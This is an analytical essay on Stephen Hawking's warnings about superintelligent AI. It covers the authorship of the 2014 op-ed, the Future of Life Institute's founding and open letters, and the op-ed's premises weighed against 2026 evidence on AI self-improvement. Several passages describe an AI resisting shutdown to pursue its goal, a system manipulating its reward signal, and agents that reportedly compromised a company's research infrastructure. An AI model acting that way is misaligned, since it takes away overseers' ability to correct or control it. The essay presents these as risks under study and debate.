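# Stephen Hawking, the Future of Life Institute and his warnings about superintelligent AI

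## Hawking, the Future of Life Institute and the writing of the 2014 op-ed

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist whose book *A Brief History of Time* made him probably the best-known scientist alive. In his last four years he warned repeatedly that machines more intelligent than people might escape human control. The warning first reached a mass audience in April 2014, in an opinion article that Hawking signed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. That spring Tegmark and four others were setting up the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). Hawking became one of the first members of its scientific advisory board and stayed on it until he died.

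Hawking did no research in AI. According to Physics Today's *Stephen Hawking (1942–2018)* (2018), much of his work examined the interplay between general relativity and quantum mechanics, and his most famous discovery was that black holes evaporate. Because his authority came from physics, it is fair to ask how much of the warning was his own and how good it was.

### What Hawking had said before 2014

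Hawking had been making predictions about intelligent computers since at least 1998. In March of that year he lectured at the White House on science in the next thousand years, and The Independent, a London newspaper, reported his view that computers "have speed but no intelligence" for the time being. He used Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months, to conclude that computers would one day match the complexity of the human brain and act intelligently. He also predicted that somebody would sooner or later use genetic engineering to design an improved human. He was wary of exponential curves in general, and in the text of the lecture, the White House's *Science in the Next Millennium*, he joked that on present trends the world's electricity consumption would make the Earth glow red hot by 2600. His prediction about computers, however, required Moore's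 law to hold only until they matched the brain's complexity.

In 2001, the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking which was more likely to succeed mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super race. He replied that changes to the human genetic code take about 18 years to show their effect, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. (At that rate, speed and memory would each grow about 4,000-fold in 18 years.) "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over," he warned. He called for the urgent development of direct connections between brains and computers, so that the machines would add to human intelligence.

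Those are Hawking's own words in English, which Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, got from him after the press had garbled them. The interview had been translated from English into German and back, and the emphasis had shifted from brain connections to breeding. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking: it's time for GM people*, reported in The Independent that Hawking wanted humans genetically engineered to keep ahead of computers, though Hawking had called that route slow.

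Hawking's 2001 answer is thin as an argument. He did not explain why a computer that became intelligent would take over, and he mentioned neither machines that redesign themselves nor the goals such machines might have. But the fear was his own, and he had voiced it thirteen years before FLI existed. He still held it in December 2014, when he gave the Financial Times almost the same answer in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, including the figures of 18 years and 18 months.

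### The ideas behind the op-ed

The 2014 article drew on older ideas about machines that surpass their makers, and four terms from those ideas recur in discussions of the subject.

*Superintelligence* means machine intelligence far beyond any human's in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book with that title in the autumn of 2014, a few months after the op-ed.

An *intelligence explosion* is one way superintelligent AI could arise. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965, in a passage that Tegmark (2017) quotes. If people built a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, it would also be better than people at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last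 invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to explain how people could control it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the term *singularity* for what such an explosion would bring. In *Life As We Know It*, an essay for Edge, Tegmark paraphrased Vinge's 1993 argument that the singularity marked a point beyond which nobody could make reliable predictions.

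The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens the existence of the human species. The term usually also covers disasters that humanity would survive but that would permanently and drastically reduce its prospects.

### Two advisory boards

Hawking entered this circle through the Cambridge centre, CSER. Its founders were the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who put up the first money. The earliest list of advisers, in the Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, has three Cambridge names but not Hawking's, though Tegmark already appears among the outside advisers. Hawking had joined by September 2013, when The Independent ran a report on a speech by Rees under the headline *Stephen Hawking's on the team*. After Hawking's death,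 CSER's *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018) thanked him for helping to get the centre off the ground "between 2011 and 2015" and for his continued service on its board.

FLI began a few months later in the United States. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces it to his New Year's resolution for 2014, which was to stop complaining about anything without thinking seriously about what he could do about it. He and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, spent his January book tour planning a non-profit, and she insisted that it have a cheerful name. On 22 January, over dinner in Santa Cruz, they recruited the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The following week Tegmark visited the London offices of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million, and came away feeling that its attempt to "solve intelligence" might really succeed. The next evening he described the plan to Tallinn, who within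 an hour promised up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, was the fifth founder.

The new group held its first meeting at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014, with about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area. They agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but that the first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. The founders celebrated FLI's incorporation on 23 May and launched it publicly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the next day.

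Nobody seems to have recorded the day Hawking joined the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. The institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* calls him "a founding member" of the board, and Tegmark used much the same phrase in the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Tegmark also lists recruiting the board among the tasks of getting started, along with incorporating and launching a website. That puts Hawking's arrival close to the op-ed, though it is unclear whether he joined the board or signed the article first.

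Three of the op-ed's four writers, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, were advisers to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) before FLI held its first meeting. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists Russell as a CSER adviser.

### How the article came about

At the March meeting, Wilczek suggested that FLI start by writing an op-ed to make the issue harder to ignore. He taught physics at MIT with Tegmark and had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for work on the strong nuclear force. Tegmark then asked Hawking, whom he knew as a colleague in physics, and Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, to be co-authors. Both agreed. Tegmark and Russell first met in June, in a Paris café, two months after the article came out.

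The op-ed then went through "many edits", though Tegmark does not say who made them. The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down, so he posted it on his blog at The Huffington Post, a news and opinion site, on 19 April 2014, five weeks after the meeting. Arianna Huffington, who ran the site, emailed to say she was thrilled and would put it at the top of the front page. Tegmark credits that placement with a wave of press coverage that lasted the rest of the year. He is hardly a neutral judge, but he also credits Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Bostrom's book with helping to keep the debate going.

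*Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), by Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek, introduces its subject through the film *Transcendence* in its first sentence. The thriller, with Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman, opened in American cinemas that weekend. The blogger who reposted the article three days later remarked that it was unusual to see Hawking co-write an opinion piece, especially about a blockbuster.

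In the epilogue of his book, Tegmark counts the op-ed as FLI's first project. The institute's founder and one of his MIT colleagues planned the article at an FLI meeting and then invited Hawking to join them, so the idea originated with FLI rather than with Hawking.

The Independent printed a second version on 1 May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), which lists the authors alphabetically. Reposts of the American version put Tegmark ahead of Russell. Hawking comes first in both, but his place in an alphabetical list doesn't show who did the work. The changes to the text are small and look like a sub-editor's. The London version changed "our worst mistake ever" to "our worst mistake in history" and the aliens' "text message" to a "message", and cut a phrase about "scientists, industrialists and generals" from the last sentence. It also corrected the name of CSER, which the American version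 had called the "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk" even though three of the centre's advisers were among the writers.

### Whose sentences?

Much of the op-ed's content predated April 2014. Tegmark had written his essay for Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one big question a year, in answer to its 2013 question about what people should be worried about. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, spoke to Russell two weeks before FLI's first meeting. The table compares the Huffington Post version of the op-ed with Tegmark's essay and GiveWell's conversation with Russell.

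| Subject | 2014 op-ed | Tegmark's essay for Edge | GiveWell's notes on Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | "no physical law precluding particles from being organized in ways that perform" better computations than brains | "no physical law precluding particles from being arranged in ways that can perform" better computations | Nothing similar |
| Intelligence explosion | "machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their design even further" | "machines with superhuman intelligence could rapidly design even better machines" | Nothing similar |
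| Powers of such machines | "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" | "outsmarting all financial markets", then out-inventing researchers and "out-manipulating all human leaders" | Nothing similar |
| Stakes | "the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity" | "the best or worst thing ever to happen to life as we know it" | Large impact, probably good on balance, very uncertain |
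| Autonomous weapons | Systems that "choose and eliminate their own targets"; the UN and Human Rights Watch want a treaty | Nothing similar | Drones that could "acquire and eliminate human targets"; the UN and Human Rights Watch support a ban |
| Neglect | "little serious research is devoted to these issues" | "we largely ignore it" | "There is little research on AI risks now" |
| Alien message | Aliens announce that they will arrive in a few decades | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
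| Control | Short-term impact depends on who controls AI, long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all" | "Whoever or whatever controls this technology" would become the richest and most powerful | Who may "possess or use such systems" is the key question for one type of AI |

The first four rows suggest that Tegmark was the source. The sentence about particles has changed by a word or two. The list of powers has the same targets in the same order, except that it omits the patents and adds some weapons at the end. The "best or worst thing" line was a favourite of Tegmark's and appears again in a later essay for Edge.

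In May 2014, a Swedish mathematician who knew Tegmark's earlier writing noted on his blog that The Independent had made Hawking the front man. His best guess was that, of the four, Tegmark had started the article and written it. He was nearly right about who started it, since Wilczek made the suggestion and Tegmark carried it out. The wording supports his guess about who wrote it, at least for the middle of the article, which contains the argument about superintelligence.

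Russell's contribution is harder to identify. The weapons passage resembles what he told GiveWell, with the same two organisations and the verb "eliminate", and Tegmark's essay has nothing like it. But the notes are GiveWell's summary of what Russell said, and the campaign against autonomous weapons was public knowledge. The alien message and the second half of the sentence on control, probably the two most memorable things in the piece, appear in neither earlier text, and any of the four could have written either one. Good's condition about docility is a distant precursor of the control sentence.

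The op-ed lacks the arguments that Hawking is known to have made himself. It does not compare 18 months with 18 years or mention genetic engineering or wiring brains to computers, although he returned to the first two within eight months, when he spoke to the Financial Times. If he had drafted a substantial part of the article, one would expect some trace of these arguments. But this is only negative evidence, since he may have cut or reworded other people's sentences, and an editor may have cut his. Tegmark wrote in FLI's memorial that Hawking sometimes answered his emails faster than his graduate students did, so Hawking could evidently take part in a quick exchange of drafts. Tegmark does not say whether he did so for the op-ed.

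Hawking's signature shows that he was willing to endorse the argument, and there is some evidence that he absorbed it. In December 2014 he told the Financial Times that AI could become a real danger if it became able to design improvements to itself. This idea, which is Good's, appears in the op-ed but not in the 2001 answer, although Hawking could just as well have picked it up at CSER. So he feared that computers might take over long before he had anything to do with FLI, but the op-ed's particular argument and much of its phrasing most likely came to him from Tegmark.

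### One name in the headline, two missing from the notes

Readers in 2014 had little chance of seeing any of this. The headline in The Independent put the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" in quotation marks after Stephen Hawking's name, though the question is not in the article. The photograph was of Hawking, and its caption credited the suggestion to him. Only the line under the headline mentioned "a group of leading scientists". In *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI*, Payne (2014) shared the piece with readers of a robotics website under Hawking's name alone. A political blog reposted it as *Beware of Super Machines* (2014), with Hawking's name, misspelt, as the rest of the heading.

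The author notes at the foot of the article also omit any mention of FLI or CSER. In both versions, they list university posts, prizes and books: Hawking is a director of research at Cambridge, Tegmark a physics professor at MIT. Yet the article says in its last paragraph that almost nobody does serious research on the risks outside a few non-profit institutes, and FLI and CSER are among the four it names. Tegmark had founded FLI the month before, and he, Hawking and Russell advised CSER. Wilczek, who had proposed the article at FLI's first meeting, was on FLI's board by the time of its launch in May, according to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that was also one of the four.

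CSER openly advertised the connection, so it would be too much to call this concealment. Moss (2014) announced on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website on 6 May that three of the authors sat on the centre's board, and CSER introduced them as its advisers in its own notice. But someone who read only the newspaper would have taken the four for disinterested professors recommending other people's work. The recommendation of FLI was also premature, because the op-ed was the institute's first project and it had no research to point to yet.

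## What the op-ed argues and how its claims have held up

The op-ed runs to only about 500 words, and some of those go on a film, so its argument is very compressed. Its authors did not number their premises, but there are five:

1. No physical law stops matter from computing better than human brains do.
2. Machines more intelligent than people could improve their own design again and again, which would set off an intelligence explosion.
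3. Such machines could outdo people in financial markets, invention, political manipulation and weapons.
4. In the short run, the impact of AI depends on who controls it. In the long run, it depends on whether anyone can control it at all.
5. Almost nobody outside a few non-profit institutes does serious research on the problem.

The op-ed, as printed in The Independent, ends mildly by asking everyone to think about what they can do now to get the benefits of AI and avoid the risks. It does not call for a ban or a pause on AI research, and it names no sum of money. It also puts the benefits first, with the end of war, disease and poverty at the top of the list.

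The op-ed discusses two nearer risks before turning to superintelligence. In the near term, armed forces were considering autonomous weapons. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation to the economy, a point the op-ed takes from *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Both risks are about who controls AI, and neither requires machines smarter than people, so these warnings could be right even if all the op-ed's longer-term claims are wrong.

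### Possible, with no date attached

The first premise is the safest of the five. Brains consist of ordinary matter, and there is no obvious reason why evolution should have reached the physical limit of intelligence. Some AI researchers still denied the premise. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell quotes a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. The report gave no argument for this, and Russell asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain.

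But superintelligent AI was as physically possible in 1814 as in 2014, so its possibility doesn't show when it might be built. To show that the matter was pressing, the op-ed cited self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri, and predicted that these would probably seem minor compared with the advances of the coming decades.

Sceptics at the time attacked this point. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the fear of superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to Tegmark, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was certain that superintelligent AI would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. Tegmark was 46 when the op-ed came out, so Brooks was ruling out roughly the next forty years.

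Russell replies to Ng that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. He also objects to Ng's comparison because nobody is shipping billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

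The asteroid reply works even if Ng was right that superintelligence was a long way off. It doesn't answer Brooks, since someone certain that nothing will arrive for forty years has little reason to prepare. Superintelligence has not arrived, so Brooks may still be right, but his certainty is harder to defend now that even sceptics put the chance of its arriving within a few years well above zero.

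### The alien message

The op-ed also uses an analogy about timing. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly answer "we'll leave the lights on" and forget about it. The op-ed says people are responding to AI in more or less that way.

The alien comparison makes the same point as Russell's asteroid, that an event can be decades away and still call for work now. But the aliens have announced when they are coming, while Ng and Brooks disputed whether superintelligent AI would arrive in that time. The comparison also fails because the aliens, like the asteroid, would come whatever people did, while people can choose when to build AI and what to build. Russell's expedition to Mars avoids this second problem because people would launch it.

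The best reply is that "people" do not choose as one body. They can choose when to build AI, but a company that holds back cannot make its rivals do the same, so from its standpoint the technology arrives anyway. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, saw something similar on a small scale in August 2026, when it restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that the computing power allotted to the Astra experiments it tracked fell by 59% in the following week, and that increases for other models offset about 85% of the fall. This happened within one company under a single management, and a restriction would presumably be less effective between competing companies or countries.

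### The missing one per cent

Tegmark had given a better answer to the problem of dates in an earlier essay for Edge, but the op-ed does not include it. He argued that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, it would be reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do. For the United States alone, that would have been about $170 billion a year.

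This argument assumes only that the chance is at least one in a hundred. To reject it, Ng would have had to put the chance below 1%, not just call the prospect remote.

The matching percentages are a rhetorical device, though. A precaution is worth paying for if the reduction in probability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost. Suppose a singularity gone wrong would destroy the equivalent of 30 years of GDP. One year of spending at 1% of GDP then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.01/30, or about one in 3,000. Thirty years of such spending would have to lower it by a full percentage point, the entire risk that Tegmark assumed. Counting the loss of all future generations makes the damage far larger and the case for spending stronger.

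The GDP figure is disputable, but the reasoning would have made the op-ed much stronger. As printed, the op-ed doesn't explain why a reader who thinks the chance is small should still care about it. It also doesn't indicate how much effort is needed, and its wording would fit a call for either a few research grants or a second Apollo programme.

### Does self-improvement speed up?

Most of the alarm in the op-ed depends on the second premise, that machines could repeatedly improve their own design. If AI improved only as fast as other technologies do, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. The op-ed gives the idea a single sentence, credited to I. J. Good, and doesn't discuss whether each round of improvement would be easier or harder than the last.

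A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose one unit of improvement enables a machine to find r further units, which lead to r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − r), so an r of one half doubles the original gain. The total grows without limit only if r stays at 1 or above.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In the simple model, r is the product of the three, so one weak stage can prevent an explosion. The second stage is the most likely to be weak, because experiments need computing power and extra researchers, human or AI, help little if they have to wait for it.

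In 2014 nobody could measure any of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now tracks what it calls the time horizon, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt them. It then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, so it measures how hard a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI works.

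On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months. Cotra guessed in January that it would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By then, METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because its test included few very long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the chart on 20 November with tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

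The tasks behind the original chart are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR has also tried tasks that call for judgment. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

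Company figures also show fast progress from a modest start. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, its second report under that main title, estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate.

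The most direct evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference, though this was not a controlled experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's judgment about bottlenecks, which decide whether r stays above 1.

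AI now helps to build better AI, and at one company it has probably come close to doubling the pace. This falls well short of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI said in September that its people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up refutes the economists who expected scarce computing power to stop the feedback loop almost at once. He doesn't think it rules out the same bottleneck a little later, which he always considered more plausible.

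Another objection is that an AI can only improve towards a goal that somebody has defined well, and defining it may be most of the work. Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has plenty of objective measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. His answer is fair for measuring progress but less good for choosing what to try next, where METR found the models weak.

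### The sceptics of 2026

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with records of real work. He calculates that, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data support, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that the gap is growing. Critics have objected, among other things, that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible, which would lower any success rate. Even so, a gap that large should make anyone wary of using a chart to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

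Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the loop itself. In a discussion with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November), Erdil puts the chance of a runaway loop on a fixed stock of computing power at 10–20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same loop above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

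All these numbers are forecasts, and nobody has a track record of predicting events of this kind. But the sceptical position has changed a lot since Ng and Brooks. The probability Erdil gives for a three-year period is ten to twenty times the lifetime probability that Tegmark thought would justify spending 1% of GDP.

### Outdoing people

In 2014, the op-ed's example of a machine beating people was a quiz show. The clearest case so far of machines out-inventing human researchers is in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports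 that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people do. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not protect chimpanzees from people.

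Kelly's point describes the AI of 2026 fairly well. Patel says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. The op-ed's premise requires AI to be superior only in the abilities that bring power, and it is unclear how far mathematics is one of them. Unlike theorems, traders and politicians react to what a machine does, and a strategy that beats the market changes the prices it depends on. Progress in mathematics therefore doesn't confirm the op-ed's claims about markets and manipulating leaders, which remain forecasts.

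### Who controls it, and whether anyone can

Hawking and his co-authors ask whether superintelligent AI could be controlled, but they don't answer the question. Critics replied that it would stay under control, or would be harmless if it did not. Russell has published answers to most of these objections.

The most common reply is that people could switch the machine off. Russell says that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen this and taken steps to prevent it, because it could not reach its objective once it was off. He gives the same answer to Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell's point is that a machine doesn't need this instinct, because staying on helps it reach almost any goal.

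Within weeks of the op-ed, a blogger writing as Singularity Utopia made a more hopeful argument. The blogger coined the term "Hawking Fallacy" for the fear of AI, arguing that a superintelligent machine would be rational and that rational beings would have no interest in eradicating humanity. Cameron (2014), in *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, found the idea appealing but noted that hoping for an outcome doesn't make it happen. Russell answers with Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a self-driving car doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it gets better at driving.

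Brooks made a subtler version of this argument. He thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had given it would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell grants that the machine may well understand, but argues that it has no reason to care if the trouble involves something people left out of its goals.

These replies are strong when applied to a machine that pursues one fixed objective, which is how Russell describes the AI of 2019. It is less clear whether they apply to current systems. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem quite nice.

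Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but it was able to shut down the service it used for training. It restored the service under tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Russell's argument, however, is about far more capable machines. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

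Christiano also shows that who controls AI could help determine whether anyone can control it, two questions the op-ed separates too neatly. He fears that China could steal a superintelligent system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, after which the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

### Who works on it now

The op-ed's premise that AI safety is neglected is no longer true as stated. In 2014 it named four non-profit institutes working on the problem. Now the companies that build the most capable systems do safety research themselves, and governments have set up bodies for it. METR, for example, has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

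It is hard to say how large the field of AI safety has become, partly because the line between safety research and work to advance AI has blurred. OpenAI, for example, hopes that the automated researcher it is building to advance AI will also do safety research.

It matters more whether safety research keeps up with AI systems, and the op-ed's complaint on that point still holds. OpenAI wrote in September that it could not assume safety research would keep up, and that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for much more than Hawking and his co-authors had, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

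## The open letters and the institute's use of Hawking's name

In the 2014 op-ed, Hawking and his co-authors complained that almost nobody was doing serious research on the risks of AI. FLI spent the rest of that year preparing a conference to change this. The conference led to an open letter, which Hawking signed. He later backed two more FLI texts, one in 2015 against autonomous weapons and one in 2017 on how to develop AI.

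### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI needed AI researchers at its conference, but many of them regarded talk of AI risk as scaremongering. Tegmark says he and his colleagues did all they could to attract them. They picked a beach resort in Puerto Rico, used Tallinn's money to make attendance free, barred journalists and chose the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Russell helped them bring well-known AI researchers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, onto the organising committee. About 70 researchers came, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

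Before the meeting, Russell and a few volunteers had condensed ideas for safety research into a draft document. The participants improved it, and the organisers circulated an open letter supporting such research, which almost everyone signed. In late December, Musk had hesitated to fund the research because he feared that a safety programme would create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers carry on while only claiming to care about safety. A week later, on 4 January, he announced that he would pay for some of it, and he eventually gave $10 million. About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, and 37 won grants. Many researchers were evidently willing to work on the problem once funding was available, so the neglect that the op-ed described was probably due in part to a lack of money.

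Hawking was probably not there and presumably signed remotely. Tegmark's caption to the group photograph names nearly eighty people, but not Hawking. The longer caption for FLI's 2017 conference, which includes people who arrived after the picture was taken, doesn't list him either.

### What the signatories asked for

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, is four paragraphs long. It says that AI is making steady progress and might even help to eradicate disease and poverty, so it is important to learn how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, by which it means that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and it does not ask anybody to stop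 anything.

Most of the letter matches, almost word for word, the introduction to the research document of the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thank twenty people by name for ideas or feedback, but not Hawking. As with the op-ed, he signed text that other people had written, though this time thousands of others signed it too.

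Russell and colleagues start with problems that were already close in 2015. They ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how this will affect wages, and whether a policy such as a basic income would help. They also ask who should be liable for accidents. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they point out, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than get credit for the lives saved. They leave open whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work, since it would need a precise definition of autonomy.

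The computer science has four parts, and each gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

| Problem | What researchers must work out | Near-term example | Difficulty with very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a self-modifying system can prove about its successors |
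| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | A robot vacuum cleaner that meets its specification and leaves the floor dirty | The system may learn to manipulate its own reward signal |
| Security | How to keep unauthorised people from manipulating the system | Defending AI in critical roles against cyberattack | The attack may come from the AI itself, so it may need a secure container |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Handing a self-driving car back to a human driver | The system has a reason to keep people from switching it off |

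The difference between verification and validity matters most for goal alignment. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a theorem can be correct but useless if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, if ψ requires a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, the robot can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again. No proof can rule out a wrong requirement in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. One proposal is to have the machine infer what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

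On control, Russell and colleagues turn the old argument about switching a machine off into a research task. They want researchers to design "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses superintelligence cautiously, at the end. It quotes an earlier panel of AI researchers that had found "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. It also explains, as the op-ed did not, why someone who thinks the chance is small should care. A modest investment in safety research makes sense as long as the probability of very capable AI is not negligible, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. This is a much smaller request than Tegmark's 1% of GDP, which makes it easier to sign.

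### "Pitfalls" and the robot uprising

FLI released the letter on 11 January. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the announcement on the institute's website, did not mention Hawking. More than 150 people had signed by then, and the count has since risen to 11,251. The total is less informative than the names at the top, because anyone could sign and volunteers had to remove entries such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet" by hand.

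Some press coverage was more alarmist than the letter, and it often focused on the famous signatories. Tegmark says that the most alarmist word in the letter was "pitfalls", yet one headline had Musk and Hawking signing "in Hopes of Preventing Robot Uprising". *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), a report for the technology site CNET, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it added that such a machine was decades away. The Register (2015) singled out Hawking, Musk and Wilczek, but it also mentioned that Hawking and Musk sat on FLI's advisory board. The op-ed had not told its readers about such ties. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* was more careful, and put the AI researchers first and Hawking and Musk in brackets.

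In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) invited people to read the letter and wonder how the media could call it "apocalyptic" within a day. In his book he says he rolled his eyes at a Daily Mail headline about Hawking and the rise of robots. He objected that the danger comes from machines that are very good at pursuing goals that differ from ours, not from robot bodies or machines that turn evil.

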